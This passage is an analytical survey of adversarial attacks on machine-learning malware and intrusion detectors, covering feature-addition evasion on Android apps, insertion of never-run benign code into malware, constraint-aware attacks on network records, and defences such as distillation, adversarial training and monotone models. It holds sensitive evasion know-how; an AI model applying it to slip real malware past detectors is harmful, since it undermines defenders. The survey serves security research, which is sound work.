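They chose the limit of 20 added features so that the altered app would not have an unusual number of them. An average malicious app would go from 62 features to 82, and a quarter of malicious apps already have about 83 or more.

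### How often the additions worked

Grosse and colleagues trained networks with one to four hidden layers of 10 to 300 neurons each. Only about 4% of the apps in DREBIN are malicious, so they also varied the share of malware in each training batch from 10% to 50%. The table gives their results for one design at all five shares, followed by the networks with the highest and lowest evasion rates and one other for comparison:

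| Neurons per hidden layer | Malware in training batches | Malware missed before the attack | False alarms | Evasion rate | Features added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 200 | 10% | 17.2% | 0.3% | 78.3% | 11.0 |
| 200, 200 | 20% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 63.5% | 13.4 |
| 200, 200 | 30% | 9.7% | 1.3% | 63.1% | 14.5 |
| 200, 200 | 40% | 8.1% | 3.2% | 64.0% | 14.8 |
| 200, 200 | 50% | 6.4% | 4.0% | 69.4% | 13.5 |
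| 10, 10 | 40% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 55.9% | 16.1 |
| 10, 10 | 50% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 84.1% | 11.5 |
| 200, 10 | 40% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 35.3% | 17.8 |

The evasion rate counts only malware that the network had detected before the attack. The 200–200 network trained with 30% malware missed 9.7% of the unaltered malware, and after the attack it missed about 67%. The paper's text gives 50% as the lowest evasion rate, but three of the 35 networks in its results have lower rates.

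The average number of added features probably includes failed attempts, because it is closest to the limit of 20 on the networks that were hardest to fool. If every failed attempt used all 20 additions, successful attacks on the 200–200 network added about 11 features on average.

Raising the share of malware in the training data did not consistently make networks harder to fool, although Grosse and colleagues report that it generally does. Going from 30% to 40% malware lowered the evasion rate for seven of the eight designs tested at both shares, but going from 40% to 50% raised it for six of nine. For the smallest network, it rose from 56% to 84%. There was only one network for each setting, so much of this variation could be chance.

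The attack succeeded less often than JSMA did on digits (97%). They attribute the lower success rate to the tighter restrictions, which is plausible, since 20 additions are less than 0.004% of the features, while the attack on digits could change about 14% of the pixels.

A revised version of the paper, published in 2017, focuses on the 200–200 design and reports evasion rates of 63% to 69%. It also reports that the attack added only 89 different features across all the altered apps, about 0.04% of the manifest features. (The paper prints 0.0004%, apparently a fraction with a percent sign added.) On the network trained with 30% malware, the attack added the same intent to 86.4% of the apps. On the networks trained with 40% and 50% malware, it added one particular permission to more than 80% of the apps. The networks seem to have treated a few common entries as strong evidence that an app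 was harmless, almost regardless of what else it contained.

### Fewer features, distillation and retraining

Grosse and colleagues tried several defences on the 200–200 design. They hoped that training on fewer features would leave the attacker with fewer options, but it usually made the networks easier to fool. Training only on manifest features raised the evasion rate to as much as 99%, probably because the attacker could then add any absent feature that the network used.

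Removing the largest feature groups or the rarest features usually made the networks easier to evade too. One exception was the mildest filter on rare features, which apparently removed those found in only one app. This left 177,438 features, about a third of the total. The filter lowered the evasion rate by around 8 percentage points in one case, but the improvement was not consistent across the networks.

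Grosse and colleagues also ranked features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature reveals about whether an app is malicious. The attack evaded networks that used between 250 and 1,600 of the top-ranked features at least 70% of the time, compared with about 62% for the full network, and it needed fewer additions. With about 1,700 features the rate fell to 60%, but similar networks gave very different results. Networks trained on the lowest-ranked features were easier to evade, with an average evasion rate of 82%. The researchers suggest that each feature has more influence when there are fewer of them, so an attacker needs fewer additions.

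Defensive distillation helped more, lowering the evasion rate for the network trained with 40% malware from 64.0% in the main experiment to 38.5%. However, the distilled networks missed more malware, and their overall accuracy was only 93% to 95%. According to the 2017 version, the temperature was 10 because temperatures above 25 greatly reduced accuracy. Distillation at that temperature had reduced JSMA's success rate on digits to under 7%.

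Some of this improvement could come from gradient masking, because the attack uses probabilities. Ranking features by the difference between the two logit derivatives would give the same order and avoid the masking. Neither version of the paper tests this ranking, though the later one acknowledges that an attacker could adapt to the defences.

Grosse and colleagues trained their networks for one more epoch on 20, 100 or 250 adversarial examples. For the network originally trained with 30% malware, 100 examples lowered the evasion rate from 73% to 67%, but 250 raised it to 79%. For the network trained with 50% malware, only the set of 250 lowered the rate, from 69% to 68%.

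They conclude that retraining gives a consistent improvement, but these results are weak evidence for it. The starting point is 73%, while the main experiment gives 63% for the same design and share of malware. That ten-percentage-point difference is larger than any improvement they report from retraining. The later version suggests that too many adversarial examples make the network overfit to one style of change.

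### Adding one feature or many at once

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, included adversarial examples in training from the start. Their detector classifies Windows programs using 22,761 yes/no features, each recording whether a program contains a particular Windows API call (a request for a service from the operating system). The attacker can add any feature the program lacks but can't remove those it originally had.

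They train the network to minimise its loss on the worst version of each malicious program:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\bar{x} \in S(x)} L(\theta, \bar{x}, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $S(x)$ contains every version of program $x$ that keeps all its original features. For malware, the loss $L$ is $-\log F_1$, which grows as the network becomes less confident that the program is malicious. Training leaves benign programs unaltered, on the grounds that their developers have no reason to want them flagged.

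A program with 100 absent features already has $2^{100}$ possible versions, so the maximum has to be approximated. One method, bit coordinate ascent, flips one feature per step:

$$j = \arg\max_j\; (1-2x_j)\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}$$

The factor $(1-2x_j)$ is 1 for an absent feature and −1 for a present one, so the product estimates how much the loss will rise if that feature flips. Bit gradient ascent uses the same product but flips every feature that reaches a threshold:

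$$(1-2x_j)\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} \;\ge\; \frac{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The right-hand side is the root-mean-square of all $m$ derivatives. If four absent features have derivatives of 3, 1, 0.5 and −1, the threshold is 1.68 and only the first flips. With derivatives of 2, 2, −1 and 0, the threshold is 1.5 and the first two flip together.

Both methods immediately restore any original feature that a flip removes. They run for 50 steps and keep the version with the highest loss. Unlike the attack on Android apps, they can remove features they added earlier.

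The other two methods let features take values between 0 and 1 during the attack. They move every feature by 0.02 per step in the direction that raises the loss, then round the results to 0 or 1. Deterministic rounding uses a fixed cut-off, while randomised rounding draws a new one for each feature, so a value of 0.7 has a 70% chance of becoming 1. Like bit gradient ascent, these methods don't limit the number of additions, so a high success rate doesn't mean that a few changes are enough.

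### Two equivalent rankings with different results

Al-Dujaili and colleagues also tested the attack by Grosse and colleagues, which they distinguish from their own methods because it raises the benign output instead of the loss. With two classes, however, the derivatives differ only by a factor that is the same for every feature:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{F_1}\,\frac{\partial F_0}{\partial x_j}$$

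Bit coordinate ascent should therefore rank absent features in the same order as the earlier attack does. Yet on a detector with ordinary training, it raised the share of malware the detector missed to only 41.7%, compared with 99.7% for the earlier attack.

The formula for bit coordinate ascent suggests why. It scores removing features as well as adding them, even though the attack can't remove original ones. If removing an original feature scores highest, the method flips that feature and then restores it. The program is unchanged, so the next step selects the same feature again, and the attack makes no further progress. The earlier attack avoids this by considering only absent features.

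Vanishing gradients are a less likely explanation, because the two rounding methods follow the gradient of the same loss and also raised the share of missed malware to 99.7%.

### How each detector withstood the other attacks

Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained six detectors, one on unaltered programs and five on adversarial examples from the different attacks. Each detector had three hidden layers of 300 neurons. The test set contained 3,800 malicious and 3,800 benign programs. The table gives the percentage of malware that each detector missed, with "greedy addition" standing for the attack first used on Android apps:

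| Attack used in training | No attack | Deterministic rounding | Randomised rounding | Bit gradient | Bit coordinate | Greedy addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Deterministic rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Randomised rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Bit gradient | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
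| Bit coordinate | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Greedy addition | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Every detector resisted the attack used in its training, but most were vulnerable to at least one other. Training with deterministic rounding gave almost no protection against greedy addition. Randomised rounding gave the best overall protection, although greedy addition still evaded that detector 35% of the time.

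Training on examples made by greedy addition reduced that attack's success rate from 99.7% to 15.6%, a far larger improvement than retraining brought on Android apps. One likely reason is that these detectors were trained on new adversarial examples throughout 150 epochs, while the Android detectors were retrained for only one extra epoch. Differences in the programs and features may also have contributed.

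The detectors also differed in how readily they flagged programs, which may explain some of the differences in the table. The one trained with randomised rounding raised false alarms on 11.8% of benign programs, compared with 8.2% for the ordinary detector. The one trained on greedy addition raised them on only 4.3%, but missed 14% of malware even without an attack. Adjusting all the detectors to the same false-alarm rate would make the comparison fairer.

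Al-Dujaili and colleagues think that randomised rounding worked best because it showed the network a wider variety of malware. They estimated the number of different malicious vectors that each detector saw during training, as a multiple of the number in the original training set:

| Attack used in training | Different malicious vectors seen | Average malware missed over the five attacks |
|---|---|---|
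| Randomised rounding | 4.0 | 12% |
| Bit gradient | 3.5 | 29% |
| Deterministic rounding | 2.6 | 32% |
| Greedy addition | 1.6 | 41% |
| Bit coordinate | 1.0 | 79% |

The averages follow the order that their explanation predicts, although each method has only one detector. The average of 1.0 for bit coordinate ascent also fits the idea that this method often gets stuck and leaves programs unchanged. It must have changed some of them, because the detector trained on it learned to resist it.

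### Newer tests on Android apps

Researchers still commonly use DREBIN's features to test attacks and defences. *More Is Never Less* (2026) uses them because more Android detectors share this representation than any other. The features are also convenient for studying additions because they all record whether something is present. Windows detectors often also use other kinds of information, such as how often each byte value occurs.

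*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a contest that uses a larger DREBIN-style vector with 1,461,078 features. To qualify, a detector must raise false alarms on no more than 1% of benign apps. The contest measures how much malware the detector catches when an attacker may change 0, 25, 50 or 100 features, and the result at 100 features decides the winner.

The false-alarm rule prevents a detector from appearing robust just because it flags too many apps. Only two of the networks in the 2016 experiments would have met the rule on their own test data. Both were trained with 10% malware, and the attack evaded them 78% and 75% of the time, more often than it evaded most of the others. None of the six Windows detectors would have met the rule.

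Newer attacks can succeed with very few changes, even against detectors with defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) introduces σ-binary, an attack designed for yes/no features, and a way to convert a continuous change into a small number of yes/no changes. σ-binary needed fewer changes and succeeded more often than σ-zero and several attacks based on gradient steps. Against four defences that try to recognise adversarial inputs, it succeeded more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changes, and every time with a limit of 20. Against PAD-SMA, a stronger defence, it succeeded 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten changes and 94.56% of the time with no limit.

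These results suggest that the 2016 evasion rates may underestimate how often an attacker can evade detection with 20 changes. The comparison is indirect because the detectors differed, and the rules about which features could change may have differed too.

An attacker may not need a gradient to choose the features. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) uses large language models to choose changes to DREBIN-style features. It reports success rates of up to 97% against three kinds of detector, with an average of three attempts per app. Adversarial training reduced the success rate by more than 30% on average. Greedy addition relied on only 89 features, so a method that can guess which features look harmless might also do well without gradients.

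*More Is Never Less* proposes a defence that doesn't depend on which search the attacker uses. Its detectors are monotone, so adding a feature can never make a program look less malicious. A linear detector has this property if none of its weights are negative. In the earlier example, no added feature would then help the attacker, and the app would stay 2.5 above the threshold.

On a monotone network, the derivative of the benign class's output with respect to any feature is never positive, so greedy addition stops at the first step. A better attack wouldn't help, unlike with defensive distillation, because no combination of added features can change the result from "malicious" to "benign". However, the detector can't treat any feature as evidence that an app is harmless, which could make it harder to clear benign apps that share features with malware. The guarantee also covers only additions,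 so an attacker who can remove or replace a feature may still evade the detector.

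## Whether the changed features describe a real program or network record

An attacker can't use an edited feature vector by itself. The vector only describes an app as a list of ones and zeros or summarizes network traffic, while a malware author has to distribute an actual app and an intruder has to send actual packets. If no working program or valid network record has the altered vector, the attack exposes a weakness in the classifier but no way to exploit it. This objection doesn't apply to the digit experiments, because an attacker who can edit an image can set any pixel to any value.

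### From a feature vector back to a program

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects, such as apps, the problem space, and the set of vectors the feature space. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its vector $x = \varphi(z)$. For Android apps, the mapping is a program that lists each app's properties, and there is no general way to recover an app from its vector. Different apps can have the same vector, and some vectors match no app. The mapping also has no derivative, so an attacker who can calculate how the classifier's output depends on a feature still can't calculate how it depends on a line of code.

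They name four kinds of constraint on a change to a real object:

- Available transformations: what the attacker is able to change, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics: what has to stay the same, such as the malware's harmful behaviour.
- Plausibility: the altered object should look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change should survive routine cleaning, such as the removal of unused code.

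Meeting these constraints usually alters features that the attacker didn't intend to change. A new system call, for example, needs valid inputs and supporting code, which may have features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If the attacker wants the change $\delta$ and applies the transformation $T$, the result is

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\eta$ contains the side effects. They can help or hurt the attack.

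In the linear detector from the previous section, a malicious app scored 2.5 above the threshold, and the best feature to add had a weight of −1.2. If the code for that feature brings in two others with weights of +0.9 and +0.5, adding it raises the score by 0.2. If the code for a feature with a weight of −0.9 brings in another with a weight of −0.4, adding it lowers the score by 1.3. An attacker who ranks features by their own weights would choose the first feature, even though the second works better.

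Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. A feature-space attack, in turn, guarantees that a real one exists if the attacker can change every permitted feature to any permitted value without side effects, as with pixels. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on industrial intrusion detection, concludes from this work that feature-space success rates systematically overestimate real ones. That follows only if the feature-space attack is no more restricted than the real one. A feature-space test with a tight limit on the number of changes could underestimate the danger.

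### Moving code between real apps

To test their theory, Pierazzi and colleagues took pieces of code from benign Android apps, along with everything each piece depended on, and inserted them into Android malware behind conditions that are never true. The added code never runs, so it shouldn't affect what the malware does, but a detector that examines the app without running it still extracts the new features.

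The search is greedy, like JSMA, but ranks pieces of code instead of single features. It estimates the effect of all the new features each piece would add, including side effects, then adds pieces from the top of the ranking until the app's score is low enough. Two pieces can share a feature, which counts only once, so this ranking doesn't guarantee the smallest number of pieces, even against a linear detector.

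The experiments used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and tested the attack on DREBIN's linear detector and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. For each detector, one version of the attack stopped as soon as the app was classified as benign, and another continued until the app's score was well inside the benign range.

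| Detector | Where the attack stopped | Malware modified without tool errors | Modified apps that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | just past the threshold | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | well inside the benign range | 85% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | just past the threshold | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | well inside the benign range | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% evasion rate leaves out apps that the tools failed to modify. If those count as failures, the attack produced an evasive app for 73% to 90% of the malware that the detectors had originally caught. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in the program-analysis software rather than to a limit of the attack. But the failure rate rose as the attack had to add more to each app, which fits Papernot and colleagues' argument for making few changes.

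The number of changed features was a poor guide to the attacker's effort. Evading Sec-SVM took more features, over 50 on average, but the modified apps' general statistics were similar for both detectors and mostly within the normal range for benign apps. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. Sec-SVM's hardening didn't stop this attack, and even before any attack it caught only 69% of the test malware, compared with 90% for DREBIN.

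The main evidence that the malware still works is that the inserted code is designed never to run. Pierazzi and colleagues also installed and started the modified apps on an emulator, but they couldn't test every path through each app.

### How far the manifest rule goes

Grosse and colleagues can reply that their attack only adds manifest entries, so the attacker can read from an altered vector which lines to put in the file. Pierazzi and colleagues' theory includes this case, in which the attacker searches only features they know how to change in the real object. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, describe such additions as staying in a "safe-space", where the attacker can change features as freely as pixels without breaking the malware.

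Pierazzi and colleagues accept that the manifest additions preserve the malware's behaviour, but point out that a defender could remove them before classification. A program can check whether the app's code ever uses a requested permission, or whether a component named in the manifest exists. If the detector ignores entries that fail these checks, the attack could lose much of its effect. The manifest rule therefore works well only against a detector that doesn't compare the manifest with the code.

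Some manifest entries can also affect what an app does. Pierazzi and colleagues rule out adding intent filters, which declare the messages an app can respond to, because a new filter could make the malware appear as an option for opening PDF files. Grosse and colleagues' attack on one network added an intent to most of the apps, though this wouldn't necessarily stop the malware from working.

### A network record that breaks its own protocol

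Network intrusion detectors classify summaries of traffic. A record in NSL-KDD, a widely used collection of such summaries, has 41 features, including the protocol, the service, the amount of data sent and several counts and rates. For a neural network, each possible value of a categorical feature, such as the protocol, becomes a separate 0/1 input, and exactly one of that feature's inputs should be 1. This coding turns the 41 features into 123 inputs.

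Suppose an invented malicious record describes traffic sent with UDP, a protocol without a connection handshake, to NTP, a service for setting clocks. The attacker wants the detector to output "benign". Raising the input for IRC, a chat service, has a derivative of +3 for the benign output and −2 for the other outputs combined. Its score of 6 is the highest, so JSMA changes it from 0 to 1:

| Input | Original record | After the JSMA step | After repair |
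|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol is TCP | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Protocol is UDP | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Service is NTP | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Service is IRC | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The altered record has two services, and one of them is IRC, which uses TCP, but the record's protocol is UDP. No real connection in this dataset could produce that record. Repairing it means changing three more inputs, which raises the total from one to four.

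### JSMA with protocol rules

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, adapted JSMA to make such repairs during the search. Their adaptive JSMA also chooses whether to raise or lower each feature. With $a_i$ as the feature's effect on the target class and $b_i$ as its effect on the other classes' total, a feature is eligible if

$$a_i\,b_i < 0$$

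The attack raises the feature if $a_i$ is positive and lowers it if $a_i$ is negative. Like Wiyatno and Xu's maximal attack, it doesn't need a fixed direction, but it keeps a single target class. Sheatsley and colleagues say that this improved the success rate but don't say by how much.

The researchers chose the protocol as the "primary" feature because its value restricts many others. They counted another feature as compatible with a protocol if the two appear together in at least one training record. On NSL-KDD, this rule allows 112 inputs for TCP, 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP, a protocol for network error messages and tests.

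When the saliency map selects a feature that belongs to a different protocol, the attack switches the protocol, clears incompatible features and limits later choices to compatible ones. The reported distance includes these extra changes.

The rules check each feature against the protocol, but not against the other features. In NSL-KDD, for example, a refused TCP connection should have no data transferred. Refused connections and data transfers both occur with TCP, so the rules allow a record of a refused connection that transferred data. Because the rules are learned from the training data, they can also forbid a legitimate combination that the data didn't contain.

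### Success with the rules in place

Sheatsley and colleagues tried to make one NSL-KDD detector classify network attacks as benign. From 11,272 test records, they excluded 4,856 that were already benign and 2,532 attacks that the detector had already mistaken for benign traffic. The adaptive attack succeeded on nearly all of the remaining 3,884, changing about 4.2 input features per record on average.

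Even before any records were altered, the detector misclassified 39% of the attack records as benign. The adaptive attack often switched the service to IRC or raised the number of operations on access-control files. Both IRC and higher counts of these operations were strongly associated with benign traffic in the data. In some tests, making the same three changes to every record fooled a network more than 80% of the time.

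Sheatsley and colleagues report attack success rates above 95% both on network data with rules and on image data without them, and conclude that the rules don't appear to make a domain robust. But they didn't run the attack on the same network data with and without the rules. The image classifiers had different inputs, classes and architectures, so the similar success rates don't show how much the rules affected the attack.

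Even a valid record may no longer describe the original attack. If the UDP record in the example came from a flood of NTP traffic, the repaired version describes a chat connection instead. To change a count of recent connections, the attacker would have to send different traffic around the connection, which could alter other records.

Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily check whether an altered record preserves the attack. They instead put random sets of features off limits, without deciding which ones matter to the attack, and tried to alter 317 malicious records that the detector had classified correctly with high confidence. The success rate began to fall noticeably when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features, and was just under 50% with five.

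This suggests that an attacker may not need control of most features. But a real intruder may not be able to change five randomly chosen features, and the detector may rely most on the features that define the attack. As printed, the repair algorithm can switch the protocol without checking whether the attacker controls it. If the experiment used that version unchanged, some successful attacks may have required control of more features than reported.

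### Whether the rules protect the detector

In their 2021 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues concluded instead that domain constraints add robustness. They tested NSL-KDD, reduced to 11 features, and a dataset of phishing websites with ten features. An algorithm learned the constraints by starting with every possible rule of a given form and deleting each rule that a real record broke.

Suppose the real records contain SSH (remote login) over TCP, NTP over UDP, and DNS (internet address lookup) over both. One surviving rule is "the protocol is TCP, or the service is NTP or DNS", which rules out SSH over UDP. The corresponding rule for UDP, "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS", rules out NTP over TCP.

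The study compared two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes many small steps and can change all the features. The study's own attack changes the highest-scoring feature at each step, using a saliency map that covers both increases and decreases in a feature's value. After each attack, a solver tried to turn invalid examples into valid ones by changing up to 20% of the features, which meant at most two in these datasets.

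| Result | PGD | Saliency attack |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid examples after 10 steps | nearly 60% | 10% in the worst case |
| Phishing examples that the solver could repair | about 60% | nearly all |

When PGD took more steps, up to 82% of its examples broke the rules. Repairing the examples restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy on phishing websites, partly because some repaired examples no longer fooled the classifier and partly because examples that remained invalid were counted as correct classifications.

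This scoring makes sense if a separate check would reject invalid records, but it doesn't rule out a valid adversarial example. PGD followed by a repair may be a poor way to find one, just as the probability version of JSMA was a poor way to find adversarial examples for distilled networks.

The 2020 and 2021 conclusions therefore conflict less than they seem to. The rules hindered an attack that changes many features, while the sparse attack usually did not break them. But the form of the 2021 rules also favours sparse changes. The experiments limited each rule to one value per feature to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. A record satisfies such a rule if any one of its features has the value listed for that feature, so changing one feature breaks the rule only if no other feature satisfies it.

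In the small example with SSH, NTP and DNS, this permissive setting would leave no rules, because each candidate conflicts with at least one real record. The 10% figure therefore doesn't show that sparse changes would pass a strict protocol check. A single wrong change to the service can make a record invalid, as in the invented NTP record.

Sheatsley and colleagues also required each altered feature to stay within the range seen for the record's original class. If every flooding attack in the data has a packet rate above a certain value, the attacker can't lower the rate below that value. This makes it more likely that the record still describes the same kind of attack, but checking each feature's range separately can't guarantee that the values would work together.

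### Validity checks in newer studies

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven attacks, including JSMA, against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. They then filtered out examples with impossible categories or with services and connection flags that didn't match the protocol. The attack with the highest share of invalid examples had 80.3%.

Grini and colleagues consider JSMA the most practical of the seven attacks because it changes few features. However, Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the lowest share of invalid examples, so changing few features wasn't the best predictor of validity. Filtering greatly reduced most attacks' success, although JSMA became more successful against one of the other classifiers they tested. The researchers conclude that constraints make models more robust, but also that constraints often make attacks more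 effective, and these conclusions are hard to reconcile.

The exact share of invalid examples may depend on how the filter converts yes/no inputs to whole numbers. According to the paper's text, the filter rounds them to the nearest whole number, but the pseudocode converts them to integers, which in many programming languages turns 0.9 into 0. A record whose protocol input fell slightly below 1 could then lose its protocol and fail the check, even though rounding would have restored the input to 1.

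*TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular data, finds that PGD and two related methods change about 80% to 100% of the features in most tests. Most of the attacks it covers, though not PGD, mainly change numeric features and leave categorical ones alone. This helps them avoid mismatching protocols and services, but they could still produce impossible combinations of numbers.

Explicitly limiting the number of changes may not do much to keep records realistic. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) uses a generative model to keep altered records close to real ones. Adding $L_0$ or $L_1$ penalties had limited effect, possibly because the generative model already limited the changes. A literature review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), warns that even a small change can break a rule in a way an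 expert would notice. It cites TabularBench, a benchmark that removes invalid examples before measuring robustness.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) runs several attacks with and without constraints and finds that enforcing the constraints adds little time. One of the attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack, kept a category valid only when constrained.

Passing a set of rules is only one test of whether a record could be real. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studies explanations of detectors' decisions rather than attacks, uses rules such as requiring TCP-only flags to be zero for other protocols. It treats as separate questions whether the record resembles observed data and whether anyone can reconstruct the original network event from it. The repaired NTP record obeys the protocol rule,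 but an attacker can't infer from this which packets to send.

Nassiri et al. (2026) alter network features without applying protocol limits in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. They describe the results as weaknesses in the model, not as evidence that every altered record could come from real traffic.
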